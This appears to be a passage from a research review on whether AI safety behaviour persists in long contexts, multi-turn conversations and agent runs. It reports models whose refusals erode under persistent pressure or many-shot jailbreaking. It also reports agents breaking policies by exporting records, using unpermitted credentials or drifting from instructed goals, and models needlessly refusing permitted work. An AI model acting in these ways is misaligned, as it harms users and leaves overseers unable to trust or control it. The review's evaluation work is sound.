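An agent can refuse far fewer harmful tasks in a long context and still do about the same amount of harm, because the added text can also make it worse at completing them. Suppose an agent refuses 80% of harmful tasks and completes 70% of the rest, or 14% overall. With long padding, it refuses only 10% but completes just 15% of the rest, or 13.5% overall.

Something close to this may have happened with Grok 4 Fast, whose performance on harmless tasks collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens of padding. At 200,000 tokens it was barely capable of any task, so it could do little harm. The lost refusals still matter, because a later model might stop refusing at that length while still being able to carry out harmful requests.

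Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated unwillingness from inability more directly in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They asked five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, random harmless Wikipedia articles, articles on the same topic that didn't contain the answer, and a set that did. Every model responded most safely with the random articles, so extra text alone didn't make models less safe in this test.

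But part of that safety came from replies saying that the documents lacked the information. Phi-4 had no documents when it called a question about a violent method from a certain book inappropriate. When it had articles about gardening, it answered that they didn't mention the book. Both replies count as refusals, although the second doesn't address the harm.

The effect of adding documents depends heavily on what they contain. Ministral-3-8B correctly answered 26% of the harmful questions with no documents, 1% with random ones and 91% when the documents held the answer. Testing it only with random text would have made it look almost perfectly safe. The on-topic articles had mixed effects, but they made Qwen-2.5-7B more harmful than it was with no documents. In one case it wrote that the articles didn't contain the method and then supplied one itself.

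Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by counting refusals more strictly. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a refusal only if the model says that the request is harmful or not allowed, and records inability separately. For agents with tools, it also checks whether the model called the function that would carry out the request. Researchers can check for that call directly, but they need a judge to classify the reason for a refusal in a chat, and the judge can be wrong. For *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the judge that sorted refusals by reason agreed with human annotators 85% of the time.

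### What padding leaves out

The main advantage of padding is that only the added text changes, whereas many things change at once in a real agent run. Padding also takes little effort, and an experimenter can set its length exactly.

But the text in a real run isn't filler. It records what the user asked for, what the agent has done so far and what worked. To see how much this adds, let U be the rate of unsafe behaviour with a given kind of text in the context. The total effect of a working history then splits into two parts:

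U(history) − U(none) = [U(filler) − U(none)] + [U(history) − U(filler)]

where the filler is as long as the history. The first bracket is the effect of length, and padding experiments measure only that. The second is the effect of what the history contains.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents kept notes on harmless tasks they had completed and consulted the three most relevant notes for each new task. For comparison, the team replaced the notes with descriptive detail in the system instructions, keeping the prompt the same length. The table gives the share of harmful web tasks in which the agent behaved unsafely.

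| Model | No notes | Filler of equal length | Real notes | Effect of length | Effect of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 38% | 51% | 1 point | 13 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 17% | 22% | 0 points | 5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 49% | 64% | 1 point | 15 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 41% | 51% | 2 points | 10 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 68% | 79% | 3 points | 11 points |

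Nearly all of the increase came from the content of the notes. On a second benchmark, of household tasks, two of the five models were slightly safer with the filler than with no notes, but all five again had a higher unsafe rate with the real notes than with the filler. According to Zhao and colleagues, the notes push the agent towards acting because they describe how to get things done and contain almost nothing about when to hold back.

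A padding test would have shown almost no problem here. However, three notes add far less text than a long run does, so we can't use the small effect of length in this experiment to predict the effect of 200,000 tokens.

Completing ordinary tasks first can also make an agent safer. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) had seven open models complete up to 20 ordinary tasks before receiving a harmful one. On AgentHarm, the benchmark that Hadeliya and colleagues padded, the share of safe responses rose by 23 points on average. On the team's own benchmark, Llama-3.3-70B gained 38 points after real tasks and Qwen3-30B gained 20. When random text replaced both the requests and the replies, Llama-3.3-70B gained only 12 points and Qwen3-30B lost 2. But Qwen3.5-9B gained more from the random text (24 points) than from the real tasks (14 points).

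The content of the history can make a model more or less safe, and tests that pad a prompt with extra text may not predict the size or even the direction of the effect in a working agent. The two studies used different kinds of history. Notes on how to succeed at similar tasks may encourage a model to act more than a plain record of unrelated jobs does, but no one has compared the two on the same models.

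The agent also doesn't need to remember anything from the filler. A padding test always puts the full harmful request in the prompt, which is like repeating a user's rule every time. But in the experiment by Shen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 broke the user's rule mostly when the rule appeared only in a long earlier conversation.

In the billing run, padding would mean putting 400,000 tokens of fiction before the search result that contains the password. That would test whether the agent can still recognize an administrator's password as sensitive. It would leave out the permissions set at step 1, the 239 steps of work already done, and the one failing test that keeps the agent from finishing the job.

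A better experiment would give three agents the same search result. One would have the real transcript up to step 239, another would have the original instructions and filler of the same length, and the third would start fresh. Each agent would also be tested on a version in which the user has explicitly allowed it to use the password. An agent that stops only when it lacks permission has understood the difference, but one that stops in both cases may just be stuck.

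## Does safe behaviour last over many turns?

Researchers have also built up the history of chats and agent runs turn by turn, instead of padding a prompt, so that the model's own earlier replies become part of the context. Safety fell steeply when a simulated user kept pressing for something harmful. In long ordinary conversations, though, models playing a character came to refuse more harmful requests, and some recent agents followed their instructions almost perfectly.

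### A user who keeps asking

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. Each conversation began with a harmful request for either specialized medical advice or dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the same model then played a user who kept pursuing the request. A classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every message safe or unsafe.

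Depth counts messages from both sides, so depth 11 is the model's 6th reply and depth 101 is its 51st. In the short experiment, the model and the simulated user each wrote two alternative messages at every turn, which produced 2,048 different conversations by depth 11. Salmani and Lewis repeated this with ten random seeds for each model and request. Because branching doubles the number of conversations with every message, the long experiment instead followed 2,500 unbranched conversations per model and request to depth 101. The table gives the share of safe replies.

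| Model | Request | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The safe share averages 49% across the six rows at depth 11 and about 30% at depth 101. In one set of Llama conversations that the paper plots, it is roughly 45% at depth 11. The decline starts around depth 3 or 4 and slows later.

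Each figure covers only the replies at one depth, so it doesn't fall merely because longer conversations offer more chances to go wrong. The starting figures are the least precise. In the short experiment, each comes from only 20 replies, so even with a score of 100%, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%.

The simulated user's messages generally became safer as the conversation went on. From about depth 30 or 40, the classifier judged about half or more of them safe for much of the remaining conversation. The model's replies didn't recover, and they became even less safe near the end, so increasingly blatant requests can't fully explain the unsafe replies. Salmani and Lewis suggest that a model's earlier concessions stay in the context and make further ones more likely.

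Salmani and Lewis are cautious about the cause, however. A message that the classifier labels safe may still serve the harmful aim indirectly. The number of turns, the user's accumulated messages and the model's previous replies also change together. They therefore describe the result as a loss of safety under persistent pressure, not as an effect of length alone. The study used two requests and one classifier, so it shows that such a decline can happen but not how common it is.

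A curve like this can even come from a model that doesn't get worse with length. Suppose that, at every point in a conversation, a safe reply has a 15% chance of leading to an unsafe one, and an unsafe reply has a 5% chance of leading back to a safe one. If s is the share of safe replies at one turn, the share at the next is

0.85s + 0.05(1 − s)

The share starts at 100%, falls to 50% by the 6th reply and eventually settles at 25%, much like the figures in the table. Yet this invented model is as likely to give an unsafe reply after 50 safe replies as after one. The match is imperfect because the invented model's curve is nearly flat after about 20 replies, whereas the real models declined further. A researcher could test whether real models behave this way by measuring how often an unsafe reply follows a safe one, early and late in the conversation.

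The early part of the decline probably has more to do with the follow-up itself than with the length of the context, because a second turn adds very little text. *TAF-MED* (2026) followed 4,000 conversations in which users asked for medical guidance and said they meant to treat themselves. The share of unsafe replies was 26% at the first turn, 63% at the second and 53% at the third. Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 24% later turned unsafe with Grok 4.3, compared with 96% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

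### Total risk and risk per turn

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents with tools in simulated workplaces. In the adversarial runs, the agent faced pressure from the user, or from files or tool results, to break a policy, for example by sending customer records to an outsider. Runs averaged 14.7 turns. A run counts as unsafe if the agent breaks the policy at any point, so the score can't fall as runs get longer, unlike the shares in the previous table.

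| Model | Unsafe within 1 turn | Within 4 turns | Within 8 turns | Full run | Matched permitted tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1% | 2% | 4% | 7% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 17% | 22% | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 24% | 33% | 41% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 35% | 47% | 58% | 62% |

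The total share of unsafe runs rises with more turns for every model, even if the risk per turn falls. If GPT-4o had kept its first-turn risk of 5%, about 54% of 15-turn runs would have been unsafe, instead of the actual 22%. Among the runs that were still safe, its risk works out to about 2% per turn between turns 2 and 8, and about 1% per turn after that. A mix of easy and hard scenarios can produce the same pattern, as in METR's data, so the drop doesn't prove that the agent became more careful.

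GPT-5.6 Sol stayed safe in nearly every run while still completing 95% of closely matched tasks that the policy allowed. It needlessly refused 6%. Claude Opus 4.6 was almost as safe but completed only 74% of the permitted tasks. Sol's failure rate rose from 3% with one attempt per set-up to 8% with five.

Part of the risk in long interactions comes from the user, who can react to each of the agent's answers. A longer conversation gives such a user more chances to find a weakness, even if the agent doesn't change. When Asif and colleagues used a simulated user that couldn't see the agent's replies, the unsafe share fell from 22% to 11% for GPT-4o and from 4% to 1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

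### A hundred rounds of ordinary conversation

Most long conversations involve no attempt to get harmful help. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) studied harmless dialogues of just over 100 rounds, where a round is one user message and one reply. They compared each of seven models with and without an assigned persona. The eight personas were fictional characters such as the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000.

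There were two kinds of dialogue. Persona-directed dialogues were interviews about the character's life and opinions. Goal-oriented dialogues consisted of everyday requests from real users, such as requests for recipes or travel plans.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues cut each of these dialogues at ten evenly spaced points, from an empty history to the full length. They asked every test question separately after each cut, so the model never had an earlier harmful test question, or its own answer to one, in its context. The questions came from XSTest, which contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones that sound similar, such as how to kill a computer program.

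At the start of a dialogue, models with a persona answered more harmful requests than models without one, and also refused more harmless ones. In both kinds of dialogue, the models with a persona refused more harmful requests as the dialogue grew longer, and behaved more like the models without one. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered a question about hurting someone with no dialogue history, but refused it after 102 rounds.

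Refusals of harmless requests rose only in the persona-directed dialogues. At the start of the interview, for example, Gemma helped stage a massacre for a television show, but it refused the same request after the full interview. Some of the added safety in these dialogues may therefore be general caution. In the goal-oriented dialogues, the models refused harmful requests more often without a similar rise in refusals of harmless ones, which is better evidence that they had become safer.

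The personas also faded faster in goal-oriented dialogues. The two kinds of dialogue still differed when Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared them at equal token counts, so the content of the conversation matters as well as its length. Each model's longest dialogue had between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, far fewer than the billing agent's 400,000.

A plausible explanation is that the persona instructions at the start of the context lost influence as the dialogue grew, so the models returned to their trained behaviour. In this experiment the trained behaviour was safer than the persona. If the opening instructions had contained a safety rule instead, the same fading could have made the models less safe.

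Two other projects measure how far a model moves from its usual assistant character, but they don't measure whether it refuses harmful requests. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of Qwen 3 32B across 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The model stayed close to its usual character in conversations about coding and writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

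Models' behaviour isn't always as steady in long coding sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) compared 23 models after real session histories and after filler text, and found drift in models from many developers. A closer analysis of up to 1,500 agent steps found that some models began to drift almost at once, others began after tens of steps, and one hardly drifted. Inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens after the history largely restored the usual style.

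### Agents with a goal to keep

For agents, researchers often study goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had agents manage money at a simulated investment firm. The instructions set a goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the firm's portfolio, while news articles and emails argued for a competing goal, such as profit. The main drift score is

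φ_b − φ_e

where φ_b is the share of the available money that the agent puts into suitable stocks when nothing pushes against its goal, and φ_e is the share in the test. If the share drops from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. A negative result counts as zero.

When simply instructed to maximize profit, four models from 2024 had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 over 30 steps. More forceful instructions to ignore emissions completely reduced drift considerably. In a harder test, the agents first pursued the competing goal as a temporary means to an end, then had to return to the main goal. All four drifted more when the first phase was longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. In 240 runs, its drift score for purchases never rose above zero, though it sometimes failed to sell a few unsuitable stocks.

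Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the 30-step pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from small fluctuations, none of these newer models drifted, but the older GPT-4o mini still did.

This is clear evidence of stability, but the task was simple. The instructions stated the goal explicitly, and an agent could pass by repeating its first sensible decision 30 times. An agent can also keep to a goal without being safe, and Menon and colleagues point out that an agent with very stable goals might be harder to correct if those goals were bad.

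*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) shows that drift can also lead towards safety. Agents completed 12 coding tasks in random order while following a rule in the project's instructions, and comments in the code argued against that rule. When the rule favoured speed over an extra security check, GPT-5 mini obeyed it at first but was breaking it in every run by the ninth task. Claude Haiku 4.5 never broke the rule, and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it in only one run out of ten.

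Agents drifted away from safety less often. Grok Code Fast 1 was instructed to anonymize user records, but it sometimes exported the full records after reading comments about the value of complete data. Violations tended to increase over the 12 tasks, mainly when the comments were present. Agents had also read more of these comments by the later tasks, so the increase doesn't show the effect of run length alone.

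### Prohibitions and requirements

Whether an instruction requires or prohibits something may also affect how long models follow it. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested models on eight formatting rules during a simulated debugging job. Some rules required something in every response, such as an incident number, and others prohibited something, such as bullet points. Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of responses at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16. It included the incident number every time.

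Some prohibitions lasted. Mistral avoided the word "however" at least 90% of the time at every depth, and Gemma 4 31B broke a prohibition in only 2 of 363 trials. Including the incident number is also easier than avoiding bullet points, because the model can copy the number from its earlier responses, while an absent bullet point leaves nothing to copy.

Gamage didn't test real security rules, but many of them are prohibitions, such as "Don't use credentials that nobody gave you", which would apply in the billing run. If these rules lose their effect in the same way, an agent could ignore them while still writing a flawless audit log.

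Repeating an instruction can help, as Shen and colleagues found when they reminded GPT-5.5 of the relevant rules. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far the word probabilities of three open models departed from those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a reference for behaviour that fits the user's goal. Over conversations of up to about ten turns, this distance D fluctuated around a fixed level instead of growing steadily. They fitted the change from one turn to the next as

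ΔD = a + bD

When b is negative, a large distance tends to shrink again, and the average change is zero at a distance of −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, reminders of the goal lowered that distance from 20.4 to 17.6.

This is a second case of stability, but it did not test safety. The negative slope is weaker evidence than it looks, because random fluctuation alone produces one. An unusually high value is more likely to be followed by a lower value than a higher one. The roughly flat curves are more convincing, but ten turns are little evidence of what happens over hundreds of steps.

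### Length, content and the model's own past

Each turn adds tokens, new material from the user or from tools, and another example of the model's own behaviour. A decline between turn 1 and turn 50 therefore doesn't by itself show a failure of length generalization. Padding experiments separate the effect of length from the effect of content, and researchers can split the effect of content once more:

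U(history) − U(filler) = [U(neutral) − U(filler)] + [U(history) − U(neutral)]

U is again the rate of unsafe behaviour, and the neutral version is the real history with the model's actions replaced by harmless ones. The first bracket measures the effect of what the user and the tools contributed, and the second that of the model's own past actions.

Arike and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind. In the first, they replaced the phase in which agents pursued the competing goal with a single repeated token, keeping the length the same. Drift was much lower in nearly every case. In the second, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless sentences. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that the agents were continuing the pattern in their context. Most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant, so they call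 this evidence only suggestive.

Length matters more in Gamage's results. Across the trials, rule-breaking rose with the number of tokens in the context, while the number of turns made no clear difference. But part of the experiment added long descriptions of extra tools, and for two models Gamage also tried neutral descriptions of similar length. The content of the tool descriptions, rather than their length, accounted for 62% of the added failures in one of these models and all of them in the other.

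Menon and colleagues gave newer models a 30-step history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted from its goal. The same models had shown no drift over 30 steps of their own, so the length of the run can't explain the drift that followed. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift. With reasoning, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the goal reliably. Nearly all the models recovered in a simpler setting, a simulated emergency room.

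An agent's own earlier actions can have a similar effect, even when there are few of them. In another test, agents spent 15 steps maximizing profit before the researchers rewrote the original instructions to ask for lower emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to switch to the new goal. Sonnet with reasoning usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did. A company would create the same situation if it withdrew a permission by editing an agent's instructions mid-run.

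## Does training on short safety examples carry over to long contexts?

Tests of finished models can't show how much of their behaviour comes from short safety data, because the models also differ in everything else they trained on. A more direct test is to train copies of one model on either short or long safety examples and compare them on the same long inputs. In the closest such comparison, short examples produced a little over 60% of the improvement that long ones did. Ordinary instruction-following seems to carry over more fully from short examples, at least in models already trained on long texts.

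### The same questions without the long text

Huang et al. made this comparison with LongSafety, a training set they released in 2024 and revised in 2025. Its 17,000 examples cover eight tasks. Five tasks pair a harmless text with a question that needs care, such as a request for legal or medical advice. Two hide harmful statements in a long document, and one has a context that is entirely harmful.

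The team fine-tuned six small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters each, on the set. Each model trained on 1,000 batches of eight examples, which is less than half of the set. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B improved little after about 400 batches, or 3,200 examples.

For these two models, Huang and colleagues also built a short control set with the same questions and safe replies, but without the long text that came with each question. They trained further versions on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, the two older sets of short safety examples. In all these comparisons, they mixed the safety data in equal parts with LongAlign, a set of long examples for training general instruction-following.

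The table shows the percentage of safe responses on LongSafetyBench, the team's own test, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. LongSafetyBench is a different test from the LongSafety benchmark (Lu et al.).

| Safety data added in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 44.7 | 52.3 |
| BeaverTails | 46.4 | 50.8 |
| LongSafety questions, long text removed | 50.4 | 59.1 |
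| LongSafety questions with the long text | 54.5 | 63.7 |

If B is the score before training, S the score after training on the short version and L the score after training on the long version, the short version's share of the gain is

(S − B) / (L − B)

This works out to between 62% and 64% for both models. Huang and colleagues conclude that combining short safety data with general long data can't produce long-context safety, but their results support only the weaker claim that this combination helps less than long safety data does.

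The choice of questions mattered about as much as the length. Replacing BeaverTails with the short LongSafety questions added 4.0 points for Llama and 8.3 for Qwen, and restoring the long text added another 4.1 and 4.6. The LongSafety questions may have helped partly because they resemble the test, since five of the test's ten tasks also appear in the training set.

### Two problems with the control

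Huang and colleagues didn't train a version on LongAlign alone, so the general long data may have produced part of the short version's gain. If LongAlign alone would have added g points, the share that belongs to short safety data is

(S − B − g) / (L − B − g)

For Llama, a g of 5 would reduce the share from 64% to 35%. The older safety sets suggest that g is smaller, because training on HH-RLHF and LongAlign together added only 1.5 points for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen. If LongAlign produced all of Llama's gain, the share is still around 60%. But HH-RLHF could have cancelled out a larger benefit from LongAlign, and only the missing control could rule that out.

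The other problem probably makes short data look worse than it is. In one training task, the model has to pick out the harmful statements in a document that also contains harmless ones. The short version removes the document, which leaves the question with nothing to refer to and takes out some of the harmful content as well as the length. A fairer control would keep the harmful statements and a paragraph or two around them, and delete only the unrelated text.

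The scores are also somewhat noisy. With 1,000 test questions, each score has a 95% margin of error of about three points, so the true gap between the short and long versions could be much smaller or larger than the four or five points measured. But the measured gap favours the long version in both models.

Long examples also improved safety more than short ones on SALAD-Bench, where the team used short requests reinforced with attack techniques. Llama's safety score rose from 6 to 14 with the short examples and to 34 with the long ones, and Qwen's rose from 7 to 15 and 36. Because the test requests were short, the long examples must have taught something besides coping with length. They may have given the models practice at noticing harm among unrelated material, or the short examples may have lost too much of their content. On SafetyBench, which also has short questions, models trained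 on the two versions scored about the same.

### What the multiple-choice test measures

LongSafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so the model doesn't have to write a reply. Each question usually has four options, representing a model that misunderstands the task, one that misses the relevant information, one that finds it but responds unsafely, and one that responds safely. The model's answer is the letter to which it gives the highest probability. With four options, random guessing would score about 25%.

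The multiple-choice format makes scoring reliable because nobody has to judge free text. But a model that picks the safe reply from a list may not write one when the prompt doesn't suggest it. Some wrong options are also comprehension errors, so a model can raise its score partly by reading better. In one task, made up of medical exam questions with a textbook chapter attached, the safe answer is the correct one.

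The test separately records whether the chosen option shows awareness of the harm. After Qwen2.5 7B was trained on the long safety data without LongAlign, its awareness rose from 71% to 76% of cases, while its safe responses rose from 51% to 67%. So most of its improvement came from responding safely to harm that it could already recognize. For Llama 3.1 8B, awareness rose more than safe responses did.

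Across all six models, the average gain was about 1 point on the five tasks that appeared in training and 12 points on the five that didn't. The gain on new tasks is encouraging because it means the models learned more than fixed answers to familiar tasks. But it is strange that they improved less on the tasks they had practised. In several of the new tasks, such as planning a revenge killing based on a crime novel, the safe option is a refusal, so the models may have learned to prefer options that sound like refusals. Testing them on matched harmless questions would show whether they did.

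### Four times the training length

Huang and colleagues cut off their training examples at 32,000 tokens, then also tested the models at 64,000 and 128,000. The table shows how many points each model gained from the long safety data, without LongAlign.

| Model | Gain at 32,000 tokens | Gain at 64,000 | Gain at 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.4 | 7.6 | 8.4 |
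| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.1 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.0 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| InternLM2.5 7B | 6.3 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| InternLM3 8B | 7.9 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| Average | 7.7 | 7.8 | 7.7 |

The average gain is the same at four times the training length, which is good evidence that the training generalizes to longer contexts. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B, which loses most of its gain at 128,000 tokens.

However, these lengths are presumably upper limits, as the 32,000 figure was. The test inputs average 41,900 tokens, and raising the limit from 64,000 to 128,000 changes nothing for an input that already fits. Looking at only the longest inputs would be a harder test. The team also notes that it studied long inputs with short outputs, so the experiment doesn't cover agents that write much of their own context.

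### Learning to follow instructions from short examples

Most instruction data is short too, so developers faced a similar question about usefulness. In 2024, Meta extended Llama 3's context from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, then found that fine-tuning on short examples alone made the model significantly worse at long tasks. Writing long examples was too tedious for human annotators, so Meta used earlier versions of the model to generate most of them. The best training mix contained only 0.1% long examples.

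That share may be larger when measured in tokens. If it is a share of examples, and long examples average 60,000 tokens and short ones average 500, the long examples supply about 11% of the tokens.

Meta then trained the model on pairs of better and worse replies, using a method called direct preference optimization. Using only short examples at this stage did not harm long-context performance, provided the fine-tuned model was already good at long tasks. Meta suspected this was because the method needed fewer updates to the model.

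In *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024) found that even the 0.1% of long examples may be unnecessary. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on another 40 billion tokens, in sequences of up to 512,000 tokens. They then fine-tuned it on UltraChat, a set of conversations averaging 1,200 tokens. Its average score on long tasks was 55.7 with UltraChat alone, 54.1 when 1% of the tokens came from generated long examples, and 43.3 when half did. Using a stronger model to generate the long examples didn't change the pattern.

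Gao and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from Meta's. Earlier models may have had too little training on long text, which the long instruction data made up for. Meta also fine-tuned on far more short data, which may weaken a model's long-context ability unless some long examples are included. On either explanation, the long examples mainly build or preserve the ability to read long texts, while the habit of following instructions can come from the short ones.

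Later studies of larger extensions had similar results. *From 128K to 4M* (2025) extended models to contexts of up to 4 million tokens and got strong results with instruction examples all under 8,000 tokens. In exploratory experiments for *Cache Me If You Can* (2025), training the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on a mix of two public sets of short examples produced an assistant almost as good as Meta's own.

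Preference training shows the same kind of transfer. In *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models with million-token contexts on preference pairs of at most 8,192 tokens. Scores on a test of long-document chat rose for all three models, from 7.32 to 8.08 for the smallest and from 8.56 to 8.76 for the one that started highest. The short pairs clearly helped on long tasks, although the earlier fine-tuning had included examples of up to 262,144 tokens. The team didn't try long preference pairs, which might have helped more.

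The reasons for using short pairs were largely practical. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) explains that reinforcement learning on long tasks takes a lot of compute and that few reward models can score such tasks properly.

### Reading long texts has to come first

Short instruction data works in these cases because the models learned to handle long texts at another stage. As Yang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on increasingly long sequences, they tracked this ability with RULER, a set of artificial tasks that involve finding and combining information in a long text.

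| Longest training sequence so far | Score at 4,000 tokens | At 32,000 | At 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 tokens | 96.8 | 92.2 | 37.6 |
| 65,536 tokens | 96.5 | 92.5 | 56.0 |
| 131,072 tokens | 96.5 | 92.6 | 83.8 |
| 262,144 tokens | 95.6 | 94.1 | 87.6 |

The first version was excellent at 32,000 tokens but poor at 128,000, so a test within its training length would have missed the problem. Training on sequences longer than the test also helped. Gao and colleagues also found that further training at 512,000 tokens gave better results than further training at 64,000, even on 64,000-token tests.

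These results support the idea that a model can learn safe behaviour from short examples and apply it in long texts that it can read well. If so, models would behave unsafely in long contexts mostly when they read them poorly, and better long-context training would improve both reading and safety.

However, developers have not settled on short data for training capabilities. When fine-tuning *Command A* (2025), Cohere alternated between sequences of 16,000 and 256,000 tokens, using three shorter sequences for each longer one. If all the sequences were full, over 80% of the tokens came from the long ones. The report's safety section covers the risks of single outputs.

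Reinforcement learning has also moved toward longer training examples. *LoongRL* (2025) trained models on inputs of about 16,000 tokens and got strong results on tests with up to 128,000. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) allowed training inputs of up to 130,000 tokens and got better results than training on LoongRL's data did. The two datasets also had different questions, so length may not explain the improvement. For agents, *KLong* (2026) splits very long runs into pieces for fine-tuning, then gradually extends the time limit during reinforcement learning.

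### Why safety may transfer less well

In most tests of instruction-following, the user states the task and the model has to carry it out. A model that has learned to do this can do it at any length, as long as it can find the information it needs. Refusing an openly harmful request at the end of a long document is similar, because the request is explicit. But when a model comes across a password during a task, it has to notice for itself that it may not have permission to use it, and UltraChat-style conversations give little practice at that.

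A long context can also contain material that pulls the model away from its safety training. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) found that an unsafe effect grew with the amount of context, and that standard safety tuning delayed this effect but did not remove it. For Llama 3, Meta added fine-tuning examples aimed at this weakness rather than relying on short refusal data, and reported far fewer violations with little or no rise in needless refusals.

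Meta also found that safety training in English did not readily carry over to other languages. Some languages benefited from the English data, while others needed more examples of their own. Llama 3 could already read and write these languages, so ability in a new setting doesn't guarantee safe behaviour there. However, a change of language differs from a change of length because it brings unfamiliar slang and cultural references, which 100,000 tokens of ordinary English need not contain.

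### Training on single replies or whole dialogues

Safety training seems to carry over less well from single replies to dialogues than from short contexts to long ones. In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared safety training on single replies with safety training on dialogues, using Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that reads both images and text. They generated 12,934 training dialogues of one to ten turns, averaging 6.2. In their test dialogues, the danger could appear at any turn after a safe opening.

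| Training | Safe in dialogues | Helpful in dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 12.6% | 27.1% |
| Fine-tuning on single turns | 21.8% | 41.9% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 17.1% | 32.4% |
| Fine-tuning on dialogues | 41.6% | 57.6% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 55.5% | 70.2% |

Fine-tuning on single turns improved safety about a third as much as fine-tuning on dialogues did. Reinforcement learning widened the gap by raising the safety score of the model trained on dialogues and lowering that of the model trained on single turns.

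In the dialogue version of this reinforcement learning, a second model acts as a tutor. It scores each reply and writes the user's next message in response, so the model practises in situations that its own replies helped to create. The training then combines the scores from the whole dialogue as

R = λm + (1 − λ)r̄

where m is the lowest score for any turn, r̄ is the average, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose a six-turn dialogue has five replies that score 1 and one that scores 0. The average is 0.83, which hardly registers the failure. With a λ of 0.5, R falls to 0.42. Without this formula, the final safety score was 51.1% instead of 55.5%, and fixed user messages in place of the tutor's had the same effect. Skipping the initial fine-tuning on dialogues did much more damage, with a final score of 24.5%.

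Some of the difference between training on single turns and training on dialogues may come from the amount of training data. The dialogues contain about 80,000 replies, so the same number of single-turn examples as dialogues would contain far fewer. The test dialogues also came from a similar process to the training dialogues, which favours the models trained on dialogues.

Hu and colleagues also report that models trained on existing single-turn sets seem much less safe in dialogues. With one such set, the 3-billion-parameter model was safe in 73% of single-turn tests but only 27% of dialogues. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because the scoring rule requires nearly every reply in a dialogue to get top marks. If a model had an independent 73% chance of getting top marks at each of 6.3 turns, it would pass only 14% of dialogues. The fall to 27% could therefore happen without the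 model getting any worse from turn to turn. The table avoids this problem because it compares all versions on the same test.

Among the larger models, SaFeR-VLM is an exception. This earlier method trains on single turns, yet it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's safety in dialogues from 25% to 55%. Fine-tuning on dialogues reached 50%, and the full method with reinforcement learning reached 65%. So a good single-turn method can transfer well, and the poor result for single-turn training in the table may be partly due to the small model.

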